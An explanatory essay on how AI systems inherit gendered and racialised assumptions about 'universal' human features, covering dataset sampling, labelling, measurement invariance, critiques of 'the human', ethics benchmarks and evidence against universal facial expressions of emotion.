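# Gender, race and the idea of universal human features in AI

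## How AI systems acquire a picture of people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems use a statistical picture of people to recognise faces, hold conversations or forecast what customers will buy. They learn this picture from photographs, text, recordings and survey answers that particular people chose, produced and sorted. Developers often assume that a model trained on data from enough people represents people in general and can therefore serve everyone. Critics reply that such a model represents only some people, and that its makers treat them as representative of everyone.

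Some developers state the assumption openly. Simile, a company that sells businesses simulated versions of their customers, wants to build a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the training material included interviews with hundreds of people, and the company also works with a panel that the polling firm Gallup recruits to represent one nation. Be.FM, which Sang (2025) introduced for the University of Michigan, also aims to predict and simulate human actions. Researchers made a bolder claim for Centaur, a language model they tuned on more than ten million trials from about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological tasks. They first presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, but, as the commentary *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out, they tempered the claim when the paper appeared in *Nature*. Most developers make the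 assumption without stating it, by releasing one model worldwide.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, likens the field's general-purpose test sets to a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, and concludes that "universal and neutral datasets don't exist". In *Race and Gender*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticizes the related belief that a product built by a narrow group of people will work for anyone, citing carmakers that crash-tested their cars on dummies with typical male proportions. Neither argument settles the matter alone, because a great deal depends on how much people vary in the feature at issue and on whether anyone checked. A programmer could learn from fifty volunteers in one city how many fingers a hand usually has, but could not reliably learn from them what a smile means in another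 country.

### Two senses of "programming"

Discussions of gendered or racialised programming conflate two things. Designers can give a machine a gender or race through its name, voice, drawn face or manner of speaking. Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) notes that voice assistants and AI companions typically get women's names, women's voices and a deferential manner. A machine can also treat people differently according to their gender or race, as when a hiring tool ranks women's applications lower. This unequal treatment does not depend on the gender or race given to the machine. An assistant with a man's voice can still give women worse career advice, and a program with no name or voice can misprice their loans.

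Developers usually choose an AI system's voice deliberately, but they seldom choose to make it treat people unequally. In a case Gebru discusses, Reuters reported that an Amazon hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Gebru attributes such behaviour to training on past hiring, so no engineer need have written the penalty as a rule. Likewise, the language models behind chatbots "aren't programmed directly by humans" but learn their own strategies from large amounts of data, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded that it did not understand how the models do most of what they do. An engineer therefore cannot remove a learned prejudice by deleting a line of code.

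The vocabulary is contested too. *Sex* usually refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes and reproductive anatomy, while *gender* refers to the roles, expectations and identities that societies attach to them, though scholars disagree about how cleanly the two separate. Gender presentation differs between cultures, which is one reason Gebru objects to software that sorts faces into "male" and "female". *Race* sorts people into groups by ancestry and appearance. Gebru holds that race is a social construct with no biological basis and that its meaning varies by place and period. She names the psychologist Steven Pinker among the scientists who still tie it to genetics. *Gendering* and *racialisation* are the processes by which others come to treat a person, or a machine, as having a gender or a race, as when someone assigns a race label to a photograph in a dataset.

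### From category to test

Suppose a phone maker wants a camera that takes the picture when everyone in the frame is smiling. Before collecting photographs, the firm has to decide what to detect. It settles on two categories, smiling and not smiling. Polite smiles, nervous smiles and the grimace of someone facing the sun must all go into one or the other. At this stage, teams often skip a step that Branford and Kraft (2026), drawing on earlier work, describe in *The Benchmark Trap*. The step is to move from a background concept, which people understand differently, to one stated definition that anyone can check the measurement against. "Raised corners of the mouth" would be such a definition. If the marketing department then advertises a happiness detector, the firm is claiming to measure something different with the same software.

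The firm next collects *training data*, the examples from which a model learns its patterns. It downloads 1,000 public photographs (a real firm would want far more), of which 900 show people in its home country and 100 show people from elsewhere. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) follows a model from data collection to release and describes several problems with such samples. The people in the sample may differ from those who will use the product, or the sampling method may reach some users more readily than others. Even a proportionate sample contains few examples of a small group. If pregnant people make up 5% of a medical dataset, the model has little data from which to learn about them. The paper gives ImageNet as a real example, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images that its makers intended for wide use. About 45% of the images came from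 the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

Psychologists call the populations that dominate samples in this way *WEIRD*, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, used the term for the societies on which behavioural scientists mostly base their claims about "people", and argued that members of those societies are frequent outliers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, over 90% of experimental participants still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries. The term's inventors warned against splitting the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, which the encyclopedia compares to naming a new species "penguins" and lumping cobras, robins and ticks together as non-penguins. The phone maker made the same mistake with its 100 photographs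 from "elsewhere".

The photographs still need answers attached to them, called *labels*, and the firm pays *annotators* to supply these. Three annotators label each picture, and the firm keeps the majority's answer. These majority labels are the *ground truth*, which the firm treats as correct when it trains and scores the detector. If two annotators call a tight-lipped face unsmiling and the third disagrees, a detector that agrees with the third is marked wrong.

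Whether more data will help depends largely on how the data is labelled. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an early version of the same framework, describes an imaginary engineer whose smile detector missed women's smiles more often than men's. She collected more photographs of women and the results improved. Her colleague was using human ratings to predict the suitability of job candidates, and his model gave women lower scores. He also collected more data, but it did not help because the new ratings were biased in the same way. The phone maker could be in either position. If its annotators count a slight smile as a smile on a man but not on a woman, because they expect women to smile broadly, another 10,000 photographs labelled this way will only reinforce the double standard in the detector. Including enough people to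 represent people in general can address the engineer's problem, but not her colleague's.

Training then adjusts the model to do well on a numerical *objective* that someone has chosen. The model is a function *f* that turns a photograph *x* into a prediction *f*(*x*). A loss, *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*), grows as the prediction departs from the label *y*, and training searches for the *f* with the lowest average loss over all the examples. Larger groups count for more in that average. If one version of the detector gets 98% of the 900 home photographs right and 70% of the 100 others, it gets 882 + 70 = 952 right in total. A version that gets 95% right in both groups gets 855 + 95 = 950, so the first version scores higher overall despite being much less accurate on the smaller group.

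The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, so the firm must also choose the threshold score at which the camera takes a picture. The camera will miss real smiles if the threshold is too high and photograph people who are merely talking if it is too low. If one group's smiles tend to score lower, a camera that uses the same threshold for everyone will miss more of them.

The phone maker wants an assistant that chats about the pictures, so it connects the detector to a language model. Developers tune such models on human ratings. According to slides from CS 61A, an introductory computer science course at the University of California, Berkeley, the model generates two responses in the same context, a person rates which is better, and developers adjust the model to give high scores to the words people tend to prefer. Offered "You all look so happy!" and "Everyone's mouth turns up at the corners",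 most raters would probably choose the warmer line. The model therefore picks up the assumption that a smile means happiness from the raters' preferences, without anyone at the firm having decided on it.

Some developers also write down what the assistant should be like. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and the company uses it in training. The model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles (Fortune, 2026), so the result depends less on raters alone and more on whoever wrote the principles. Anthropic still expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because human text plays such a large part in its training. In half a page of instructions, the phone maker names its assistant Sunny, specifies a young woman's voice and asks for cheerfulness. These choices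 gender the assistant, regardless of how the underlying detector treats the people in front of the camera.

Testing can repeat every earlier choice, because firms normally hold back part of their own data for the test. Here the held-back photographs come from the same website, with labels from the same annotators. If the mix is the same too, the phone maker will report accuracy of about 95%, which is true but hides the 70%. Public benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare their models, only partly solve this problem. Branford and Kraft argue that they tend to reflect their creators' priorities, and that elite Western institutions created most of the popular ones for question answering. Breaking the results down by gender and then separately by skin tone is not enough either, since a fault may affect only darker-skinned women. Bano and Zowghi (2026) warn that a system can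 look fair on each category separately and still disadvantage people where the categories overlap.

Once released, an AI system affects the data collected to train later systems. A camera that fires only when it recognises a smile takes no photographs of the smiles it misses, so those smiles are absent from the next year's training data. The Gender Equity Policy Institute lists such feedback among the ways AI amplifies gender bias. Gebru describes it in predictive policing, where extra patrols lead to extra arrests, which the software then counts as evidence of more crime.

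### From Cyc to general-purpose models

Scholars were asking whom "everyone" stands for well before developers turned to learning from data on today's scale. One target in the 1990s was Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to write down common sense as a vast store of explicit statements. Adam and Furnival (1995), in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, examined it through feminist epistemology, which asks what knowledge is and who counts as a knower. Philosophers traditionally write knowledge as "S knows that p" and let S be anyone. Cyc's builders similarly assumed a single consensus reality that a professor, a waitress and a six-year-old would all share. Cyc handled conflicting views by tagging minority opinions as beliefs and leaving the builders' own views untagged, as knowledge. One sample of that consensus was that a driver up to five miles per hour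 over the speed limit is unlikely to get a ticket, but this surely depends on the country and perhaps on the driver.

Adam and Furnival worked from the builders' published account of Cyc. They feared that Cyc might prescribe how women or ethnic minorities should behave, but this was conjecture, and the point about tagging holds without it. Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) extended the critique to AI in general.

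The 1995 paper also described a disagreement among feminists that is fairly similar to current disputes about remedies. Feminist empiricists think that following neutral procedures more strictly can remove sexism, which is roughly the argument for better datasets. Standpoint theorists hold that oppressed groups are better placed to understand the world truly, and Gebru's insistence that ethical AI starts with who has a seat at the table is at least related to that view. Postmodernists reject universal claims to truth. Adam and Furnival leaned toward postmodernism but conceded that, without political commitments, it means anything goes.

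Critical race scholars came to the problem through law. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term *intersectionality* for the way a person's several identities act together. She often cites a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which Gebru also recounts. The company hired women as secretaries and Black men for factory work, but hired Black women for neither job. The judges reasoned that a firm employing both women and Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. Two books on technology make arguments that do not depend on programmers being racist. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble argues that Google's search results for Black women and girls presented racist and sexualised stereotypes as neutral information. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin coined the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequities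 but seem more objective than the openly discriminatory systems of the past.

Critics now make the same complaint about general-purpose language models. Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* (2026) reported a warning from UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, that such models associate women with the home and men with careers. Adam's question about S has also become harder to answer, because a language model has no list of entries for a critic to read. A critic could read Cyc's untagged entries one by one, and its builders had labelled those entries as the world as they believed it to be.

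## What it means to call a human feature universal

Someone who calls smiling universal could be making any of four separate claims: that people smile in every society, that they smile equally often everywhere, that a smile means the same thing everywhere, or that everyone ought to value smiling. The phone maker's happiness detector works only if smiles mean the same thing everywhere, which does not follow from evidence that people smile in every society.

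### Four claims

The claim about occurrence fails if even one group lacks the feature. The anthropologist Donald Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, put the number of known universals in the hundreds and gave grammar, gossip, myths, tools, play and facial expressions as examples. Many universals are found in every society but not in every person, such as music, which many people never make.

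Brown classed weaker cases separately. Fire making is a near universal, because a very few peoples reportedly used fire without knowing how to make it. Other universals are conditional. For example, if a culture prefers one hand for greetings and oaths, it prefers the right. Some features are not universal but are surprisingly common. Many unrelated languages name the pupil of the eye after a little person, apparently because people see their own small reflection in other people's eyes.

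The claim that a feature is equally common in every group is stronger than the claim that it occurs in every group, and evidence of occurrence does not support the stronger claim. Everyone has a blood type, but type B is much more common in some populations than in others. A count in two groups is enough to refute a claim of equal frequency if the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Blood types also show that a feature can occur everywhere without meaning the same thing everywhere. Brown mentions Japanese beliefs that link blood type to marital compatibility, but a matchmaker in Oslo would probably find it odd to ask about blood type. To refute a claim that a sign means the same thing everywhere, a researcher has to find a group in which the sign is associated with something else, or less reliably with the same thing.

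No survey can settle whether everyone ought to value something. Ethnocentrism, revenge and lying are among Brown's universals, but that does not mean a hiring tool should favour its makers' compatriots. Similarly, the fact that many societies have practised slavery would matter little to someone who opposes it. Refuting a claim about what everyone ought to value requires attacking the reasons for it, perhaps by showing that they rest on a false belief or would justify something the claim's defenders could not accept.

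### When the same sign means different things

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that an outward sign relates to the inner state in the same way in every group:

P(sign | state, group) = P(sign | state)

The equation means that people in a given state show the sign with the same probability whichever group they belong to. It has to hold for every state. For scowling, the rate among angry people must be the same in all groups, and so must the rate among people who are not angry. The second condition is easy to overlook.

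Take an invented example. In a group of 1,000 people, 10% are angry at a given moment, and 30% of angry people scowl, which makes 30 angry scowls. If 10% of the other 900 scowl too (they may be concentrating, or need glasses), they add 90 more. The probability that a scowling person is angry is then

P(angry | scowl) = 30 / (30 + 90) = 25%.

A second group has just as many angry people, who scowl just as often, but 20% of the others scowl too. Those others add 180 scowls, so the probability that a scowling person is angry falls to 30 / (30 + 180), or about 14%.

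Now suppose a call centre installs a camera that reports every scowling employee as angry. In both groups it catches 30 of the 100 angry people. But it wrongly reports 90 people in the first group and 180 in the second, so someone in the second group who is not angry is twice as likely to be called in by the manager, even though the camera applies the same rule to everyone. A researcher who compared only the angry people's faces would find no difference between the groups and might well call the scowl universal.

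Counting scowls is not a reliable way to spot the problem either, as two more invented groups show.

| Group | Angry | Angry people who scowl | Others who scowl | All who scowl | Scowlers who are angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 20% | 21% | 14% |
| C | 10% | 75% | 5% | 12% | 62.5% |
| D | 40% | 30% | 10% | 18% | 67% |

People in groups A and C scowl equally often, yet a scowl is weak evidence of anger in A and fairly good evidence in C. Measurement invariance does hold between A and D, because angry people scowl at the same rate in both groups, and people who aren't angry also scowl at the same rate in both. But a scowl is much better evidence of anger in D because more people there are angry. Invariance means that people in the same state are equally likely to show the sign in either group, but how reliably an observer can infer the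 state from the sign also depends on how common the state is.

To test for invariance, researchers have to know who is angry without relying on the scowl. They can ask people, or put them in situations that make most people angry, though neither method is perfect. They cannot use annotators' labels, because these record only how the annotators read the faces, as with the smile detector. Psychologists disagree about how far invariance holds for real faces.

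### "The human" as a local norm

Some critics think that AI developers make a similar mistake about people as a whole, by taking one group's way of being human and applying it to everyone. The phrase "human-centred AI" gives them plenty to work with. Ryan (2025), in *We're only human after all*, reported more than 1,600 academic texts that use the approach and 27 universities with laboratories for it, and found it at Microsoft, Google, the G7 and the United Nations too. Eleanor Drage, in *Decoding digital prejudice*, an essay of 2021, objected that "the human" has a dark history, in which some people passed off their own values as universal and shut everyone else out. Combined with the work of two older writers, Sylvia Wynter and Donna Haraway, her objection becomes an argument with four premises:

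1. People who build and govern AI use "the human" as a standard for what a system should imitate, serve or respect.
2. The idea of the human that they inherited describes a particular kind of person.
3. People who fit the description seldom notice that it is one, so they take it for neutral.
4. Systems built to this standard work worse for people who do not fit it, or treat them as deviations.

The conclusion is that "the human" in AI is a local norm presented as universal, and that putting that norm at the centre of AI spreads it further.

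People in AI appeal to "the human", though they may not mean much by it. Guest (2025) argued in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that AI is necessarily centred on human behaviour and experience, because it is a relationship in which artefacts appear to do people's cognitive work. An alarm clock, for example, does the job of the knocker-upper who once went round waking people. If Guest is right, the label "human-centred" applies to all AI, so a critic has to look at what developers build.

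The historical premise comes mainly from the Jamaican novelist, playwright and scholar Wynter. *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (Wynter, 2003) argued that the Western bourgeois conception of the human, which she calls Man, "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". On her account, medieval Europeans defined the true self as Christian, in opposition to heretics, infidels and idolaters. Renaissance humanists redefined the human as a rational being and a subject of the state, which helped lay people escape the authority of the Church. Europeans then treated the peoples they conquered in the Americas and enslaved from Africa as the opposite of this new self. In the sixteenth century, Ginés de Sepúlveda described the difference between Spaniards and indigenous Americans as almost that between men and monkeys. By the nineteenth century the definition had become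 biological, and Europeans ranked people of African descent lowest.

Wynter grants that the same change made the modern natural sciences possible, so she does not treat it as simply a decline. Her account supports the claim that powerful people used "the human" to mean people like themselves, but it does not show that an engineer who speaks of human values today means the same. People can keep using a word after they abandon the theory behind it, as they do when they say that the sun rises.

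Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, suggests how someone can hold such a standard without noticing. She calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular the "god trick". People whom a society treats as normal are "unmarked", so they can describe others without being asked where they themselves stand. Her examples of unmarked positions are Man and White. A dataset builder who labels some voices "accented" and leaves his own unlabelled does much the same thing, as did Cyc's builders when they tagged only minority opinions as beliefs.

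Critics have less evidence that particular AI systems actually treat people who do not fit the norm as deviations. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) studied three firms that sold AI for judging job candidates from video interviews or transcripts. The firms promised to make hiring fairer by removing race and gender. Drage and Mackereth argue that race and gender are systems of power, not attributes that a programmer can take out, and that a tool that claims to recognise the ideal candidate helps to create that ideal. However, they relied on the firms' marketing because the algorithms were largely secret.

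The more direct evidence they cite comes from journalists. Bavarian Broadcasting found that changing a candidate's clothes could change the personality that one tool, Retorio, assigned. Reporters for *MIT Technology Review* found that another, myInterview, assigned an applicant a different personality when the test was taken in a different language. The applicant's personality presumably stayed the same, so speakers of different languages may well get different scores for the same trait. Such a difference is a failure of measurement invariance, but it does not show whose norm the tool had learned. To establish the full conclusion, a critic would have to show which people each system fits and which it fails.

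### The universalist reply

A universalist can accept most of this history and still object that people have a great deal in common. Brown admits that nobody can know the conditions in all societies, that most of the sampling has not been rigorous, and that psychologists have rarely worked outside the modernised West. When they did, they found that even some optical illusions are not universal. But he thinks comparing just two societies can be informative if they differ enough. His example is film that Australian prospectors shot in the 1930s, when they were the first outsiders to enter a high valley in New Guinea. Despite striking differences, the prospectors and the people they met had a lot in common, and cultural borrowing could hardly explain much of it.

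The same mental mechanism can produce different results in different societies, so variation between societies does not prove that minds differ. Brown suggests, for example, that people judge beauty by comparing faces with the average of those they see. If so, a universal mechanism would produce local standards of beauty. A model trained on beauty ratings from Seoul would learn Seoul's standard rather than the mechanism, so the mechanism's universality would not make the model fit for use in Lagos.

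Brown's further suggestion that men prefer women whose skin is lighter than the local average is less convincing, and he lists it among his more tentative ones. He explains the preference by a past link between lighter skin and fertility. The critics' suspicion is useful here, because several centuries of the racial ranking that Wynter describes could have made this preference common in many countries without its being part of human nature.

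In her chapter *In Defense of Universal Values* (2012, first published in 2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends universal values as well as universal facts. She holds that every government should secure certain capabilities for its citizens, including play, relationships in which others treat them with dignity, and some control over their political surroundings. She is concerned with what people are able to do, and leaves them free not to do it. A woman who chooses not to vote still has the capability, but she lacks it if the law or her husband keeps her from the polls.

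It is less clear how to draw up the list. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, found three methods in Nussbaum's work: interpreting how people actually understand themselves, looking for features that humans necessarily have, and seeking a consensus that people with different outlooks could share. The first method raises the question of who does the interpreting. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, judged the approach workable despite some problems of justification. According to Gasper's summary, Thanh-Dam Truong warned against a "vertical" form of persuasion that could eliminate cultural diversity, and wanted universal acceptance to come from dialogue that changes both sides. Her objection concerns how to reach universal principles and assumes that some are worth reaching.

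Critics of "the human" also seem to need a universal, because if it is wrong to exclude people, it is presumably wrong even where the local norm permits it. Few critics would be content to avoid this assumption by holding developers only to their own promises. A firm that advertises a product for everyone but tests it on a few people has failed by its own standard, but it could answer that complaint by advertising the product for some people only.

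Neither Wynter nor Haraway rejects universals altogether. Wynter contrasted the well-being of Man with that of the human species as a whole and, in *The Re-Enchantment of Humanism*, proposed a new humanism. Haraway objected to universality when it makes one language the standard for every translation. She objected equally to relativism, which she called the "mirror twin" of the claim to see everything, because both let people avoid saying where they stand. She wanted accounts of a real world that people could at least partly share.

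Drage and Mackereth also allow for such universals. They cite bell hooks's criticism that the phrase "we are all just people" helps to preserve the status quo, but they also cite Paul Gilroy, who pointed out that abolitionists appealed to a shared humanity to make racism visible. In *On centring the human*, Xonorika (2026) departs further from humanism and would rather extend recognition to animal, ecological, ancestral and machine intelligence than put the human back at the centre. Yet Xonorika's objection to a template of the rational, productive and self-contained person still depends on the idea that the people this template leaves out matter.

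The critique therefore refutes only false universals. It also gives good reason to distrust any claim of universality that has been checked only by the people it flatters. A more radical critic might say that nobody can recognise a true universal, since everyone sees from a particular position. Haraway's answer was to combine partial views, without assuming that the less powerful are always right. For an AI developer, this could mean asking people in several very different societies to test a category, and letting them reject it as well as supply examples.

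### Moral universals and ethics benchmarks

Some AI researchers build benchmarks that score models against claims about what everyone ought to value, so someone has to decide the right answers. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers who score how ethical a model is have assumed *moral realism*, often without noticing. Moral realism is the view that whether murder is wrong, for example, is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinions or customs. The researchers must also assume that people can discover such facts, since otherwise nobody could know the right answers.

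Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral facts exist. Emotivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and are no more true or false than a cheer. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, because there are no objective values. Researchers can reject both views, but LaCroix and Luccioni object that benchmark builders take the answer for granted.

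Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. A developer could score a car by how closely its choices match the average answer. But the data record what people say they want a car to do, which does not establish what it ought to do. The game's creators were careful to call their work descriptive, though several of them later used the data to propose a voting system for ethical decisions.

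Moral dilemmas are also an odd source for an answer key, since philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Some utilitarians would push him because five deaths are worse than one, while a Kantian would refuse because that would treat him merely as a means to save the others.

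LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if moral realism is false, an ethics benchmark can measure only attitudes, preferences or conventions. They consider the objection that people can correctly label pictures of unicorns although unicorns do not exist, and reply that people largely agree on what counts as a unicorn. This reply works well for trolley problems but less well for easy cases, because people agree that it is wrong to torture a child for fun at least as firmly as they agree about unicorns. A benchmark of such easy cases could usefully check whether a model departs from a very wide consensus, and its makers would not have to be moral realists.

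If moral realism is true, surveys become a less reliable way to find the right answers to moral questions. A good survey can establish a convention, because conventions depend on what people accept, but most people might be wrong about a moral fact that is independent of opinion, as whole societies were about slavery. LaCroix and Luccioni add that no test can cover all the rare situations a system may meet after release. When Google's photo software labelled two African Americans as gorillas, the company removed that label, which did not fix errors it had not yet seen. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible with current approaches even if moral facts exist. That seems too strong, since people still learn something from tests of driving and medical diagnosis, which also miss rare cases.

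LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers speak of "values" instead of "ethics" and say whose values they mean. They call values "unambiguously relative", which Nussbaum would surely deny. They also argue that even if utilitarianism were the correct theory, one would still have to ask whose utility to maximise, but classical utilitarians already answer that everyone's utility counts equally. LaCroix and Luccioni's advice does not depend on relativism, though. Suppose a benchmark includes the question of whether adult children may move an ageing parent into a care home, and 80% of raters in one country say yes but only 30% in another do. A model that answers yes matches the majority view in the first country but not in the second. A developer can truthfully report this to buyers whichever theory of ethics is right. A developer who uses only the first country's answers and reports that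 the model is ethical is also claiming that the first country is right about care homes, which the benchmark cannot show.

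## Do facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere?

Companies that sell emotion-reading software mostly rely on a psychological theory that a few emotions each have a facial expression that people everywhere make and recognise. In 2018 Microsoft's website described emotions such as anger, disgust and fear as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) quote that sentence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* as an example of what they call the common view, and spend most of the review arguing against it. The common view owes most to the American psychologist Paul Ekman, whose studies of the 1960s and 1970s went largely unchallenged for a generation.

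### Ekman's six emotions

Ekman studied happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. According to Scientific American's *Expression of Doubt*, first published in *Nature* in 2020, he chose these six because they have visible expressions, while emotions such as shame and guilt have no obvious ones. So even complete success with the six would not establish how many other emotions show on the face.

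The theory matches each emotion with an expression: a scowl for anger, a wrinkled nose for disgust, wide eyes and a gasp for fear, a frown for sadness, a smile with raised cheeks for happiness, and raised eyebrows with a dropped jaw for surprise. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen also devised the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks visible facial movement into numbered *action units*. Unit 4 lowers the brows, and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A trained coder can record these movements without deciding whether the person is angry or happy.

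In a typical experiment, people look at photographs of someone posing these faces and pick a word for each from a short list. Agreement between Americans and Japanese proves little by itself, because both may have learned the faces from the same films. Ekman and Friesen therefore studied the Fore of Papua New Guinea, some of whom had had little contact with outsiders. They told 189 adults and 130 children brief stories about emotional events and asked them to pick the photograph that matched each story. Most picked the face the theory predicted.

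Ekman also tested whether Americans could recognize Fore expressions. Fore volunteers showed how their faces would look in various stories, and 34 American students watched videotapes of nine of them and chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. They did little or no better than chance (about 17%) for surprise (27%) and fear (18%).

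Barrett and colleagues point out that until 2008, claims that people everywhere recognise the six expressions relied largely on three articles about four groups of people. Ekman and the anthropologist Richard Sorenson apparently both published results for the same 15 Sadong people in Borneo, with identical errors, but described the method differently. Ekman wrote that the participants had chosen words from a list, while Sorenson wrote that they had used their own. Sorenson also recalled that when people described what a face was doing, or called the person stupid, the researchers asked them for a feeling instead.

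### How a list of words raises agreement

Suppose 100 people see a photograph of a scowl and say in their own words what it shows. Thirty say anger, 30 concentration, 20 confusion and 20 pain. A researcher then asks the same people to choose from Ekman's six words. The 70 who didn't say anger must now pick a word they hadn't used, and happiness is plainly wrong. If 40 of them choose anger as the closest, the researcher can report that 70% of people recognised anger, although only 30% named it unprompted.

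This invented case shows the simplest way a forced choice inflates agreement. People also work by elimination, favouring words they have not used for earlier photographs. They can succeed just by telling pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. Happiness is usually the only pleasant emotion on the list, so anyone who sees that a smile is pleasant will label it correctly. Similarly, anyone who must match an angry story to either a smile or a scowl will choose the scowl. Repetition also teaches people the expected pairs. Barrett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people doing this kind of matching task appeared to recognise invented emotions from made-up expressions.

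The effect on the research could be large, because 83 of the 87 studies in a 2002 meta-analysis used only forced choice. Across all 87, people who judged faces from another culture chose the expected word from 58% of the time for fear to 88% for happiness. In a later study, speakers of several languages named faces freely, and only about 25% of answers for disgust and 49% for happiness were the expected word or a synonym. The two studies used different faces, so the list of words does not necessarily explain the whole gap. The lower figures also seem meaningful. When people can say anything, it is quite impressive if 40% of their answers to a scowl are words for anger.

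Choosing from a list cannot make people agree when they read a face very differently. Penn State's *Chapter 9*, from a textbook on emotion, describes a study in which Carlos Crivelli and colleagues asked Spaniards and Trobriand Islanders, who live off Papua New Guinea, to pick the angry face from a set. Among the Spaniards, 91% chose the scowl, compared with only 7% of the Trobrianders. More Trobrianders (30%) chose the wide-eyed gasp that Ekman's theory associates with fear. In other studies, Trobrianders also saw that face as a threat.

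Maria Gendron and colleagues found a less dramatic result among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. They told short stories to 54 Hadza participants and asked them to choose between faces. Participants picked the expected face more often than chance only when one option was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Those who had been to school or spoke Swahili did better than the others, which suggests that some of the agreement elsewhere comes from contact with other cultures. When participants described the faces in their own words, 65% called the scowl angry, but they often called frowns, gasps and wrinkled noses angry too.

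Some people did not name feelings at all. Himba people in Namibia, like the Hadza, were more likely to describe a gasping face as "looking". Anthropologists report that in some societies people generally assume they cannot know what is in someone else's mind. Such viewers might not try to work out what a face is expressing unless researchers ask them to choose an emotion word from a list.

### Building expressions from random movements

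Another problem with posed photographs is that an experimenter has already decided what an angry face looks like. Rachael Jack, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, avoids this with a method called *reverse correlation*. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* describes an early study in which a computer made 1.25-second animations, each combining a few action units picked at random from a set of 42. Participants said which of the six emotions, if any, each animation showed.

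After many trials, the researchers could calculate which movements went with which answers. If lowered brows appear in 10% of all the animations but in 40% of those that one participant calls angry, they are part of that person's idea of an angry face. This produces a model of what the person expects to see, without anyone having to pose.

Jack and colleagues compared 15 Europeans with 15 Chinese participants. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, the Europeans associated each of the six emotions with its own set of muscle movements, while the Chinese participants' sets were less consistent and overlapped. The Europeans also relied more on the mouth, and the Chinese participants more on the eyes. Thirty people is a small sample for describing two continents, though each judged a great many faces.

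*Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (Gosetti and Jack, 2026) summarises a later study of more than 60 emotions, which found evidence for both sides of the dispute. Western European and East Asian participants shared four broad patterns of facial movement, which mainly signalled how pleasant and how intense a feeling was. Each culture added what the researchers call accents. Both cultures expected delight to involve a smile and raised cheeks, but Westerners also expected raised eyebrows and a gaping mouth, while East Asians expected a more serene expression. For rage, both expected a wrinkled nose and bared teeth, but Westerners also expected a scowl and East Asians a gaping mouth.

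The accents matter in practice. When the Glasgow group replaced an animated character's standard "universal" expressions with ones modelled on East Asian participants, East Asian users recognised its emotions more accurately. Still, reverse correlation shares a weakness with Ekman's method, because participants usually choose from the researchers' list of emotion words. It also measures what people think an angry face looks like, which may differ from what their faces do when they are angry.

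### What angry people do with their faces

For the 2019 review, a journal recruited five scientists who disagreed with one another, led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. They read about 1,000 papers over two and a half years. They asked whether people in a given emotional state usually make the predicted face (reliability), whether they make it only in that state (specificity), and whether the answers hold across different groups and situations.

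The review assesses reliability using a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for particular emotions. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, while Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30% for adults in urban cultures. At either rate, a camera that detects anger by scowls would miss at least two-thirds of angry people.

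Specificity is harder to judge, because most of the studies do not report how often people make the face when they are not in the predicted state. Without that rate, nobody can work out how likely a scowling person is to be angry, or whether measurement invariance holds. Barrett and colleagues do give examples of failure. In one study, researchers restrained the arms of one-year-olds, expecting to make them angry. Only 24% made the movements of the anger face, while 54% made those of the surprise face.

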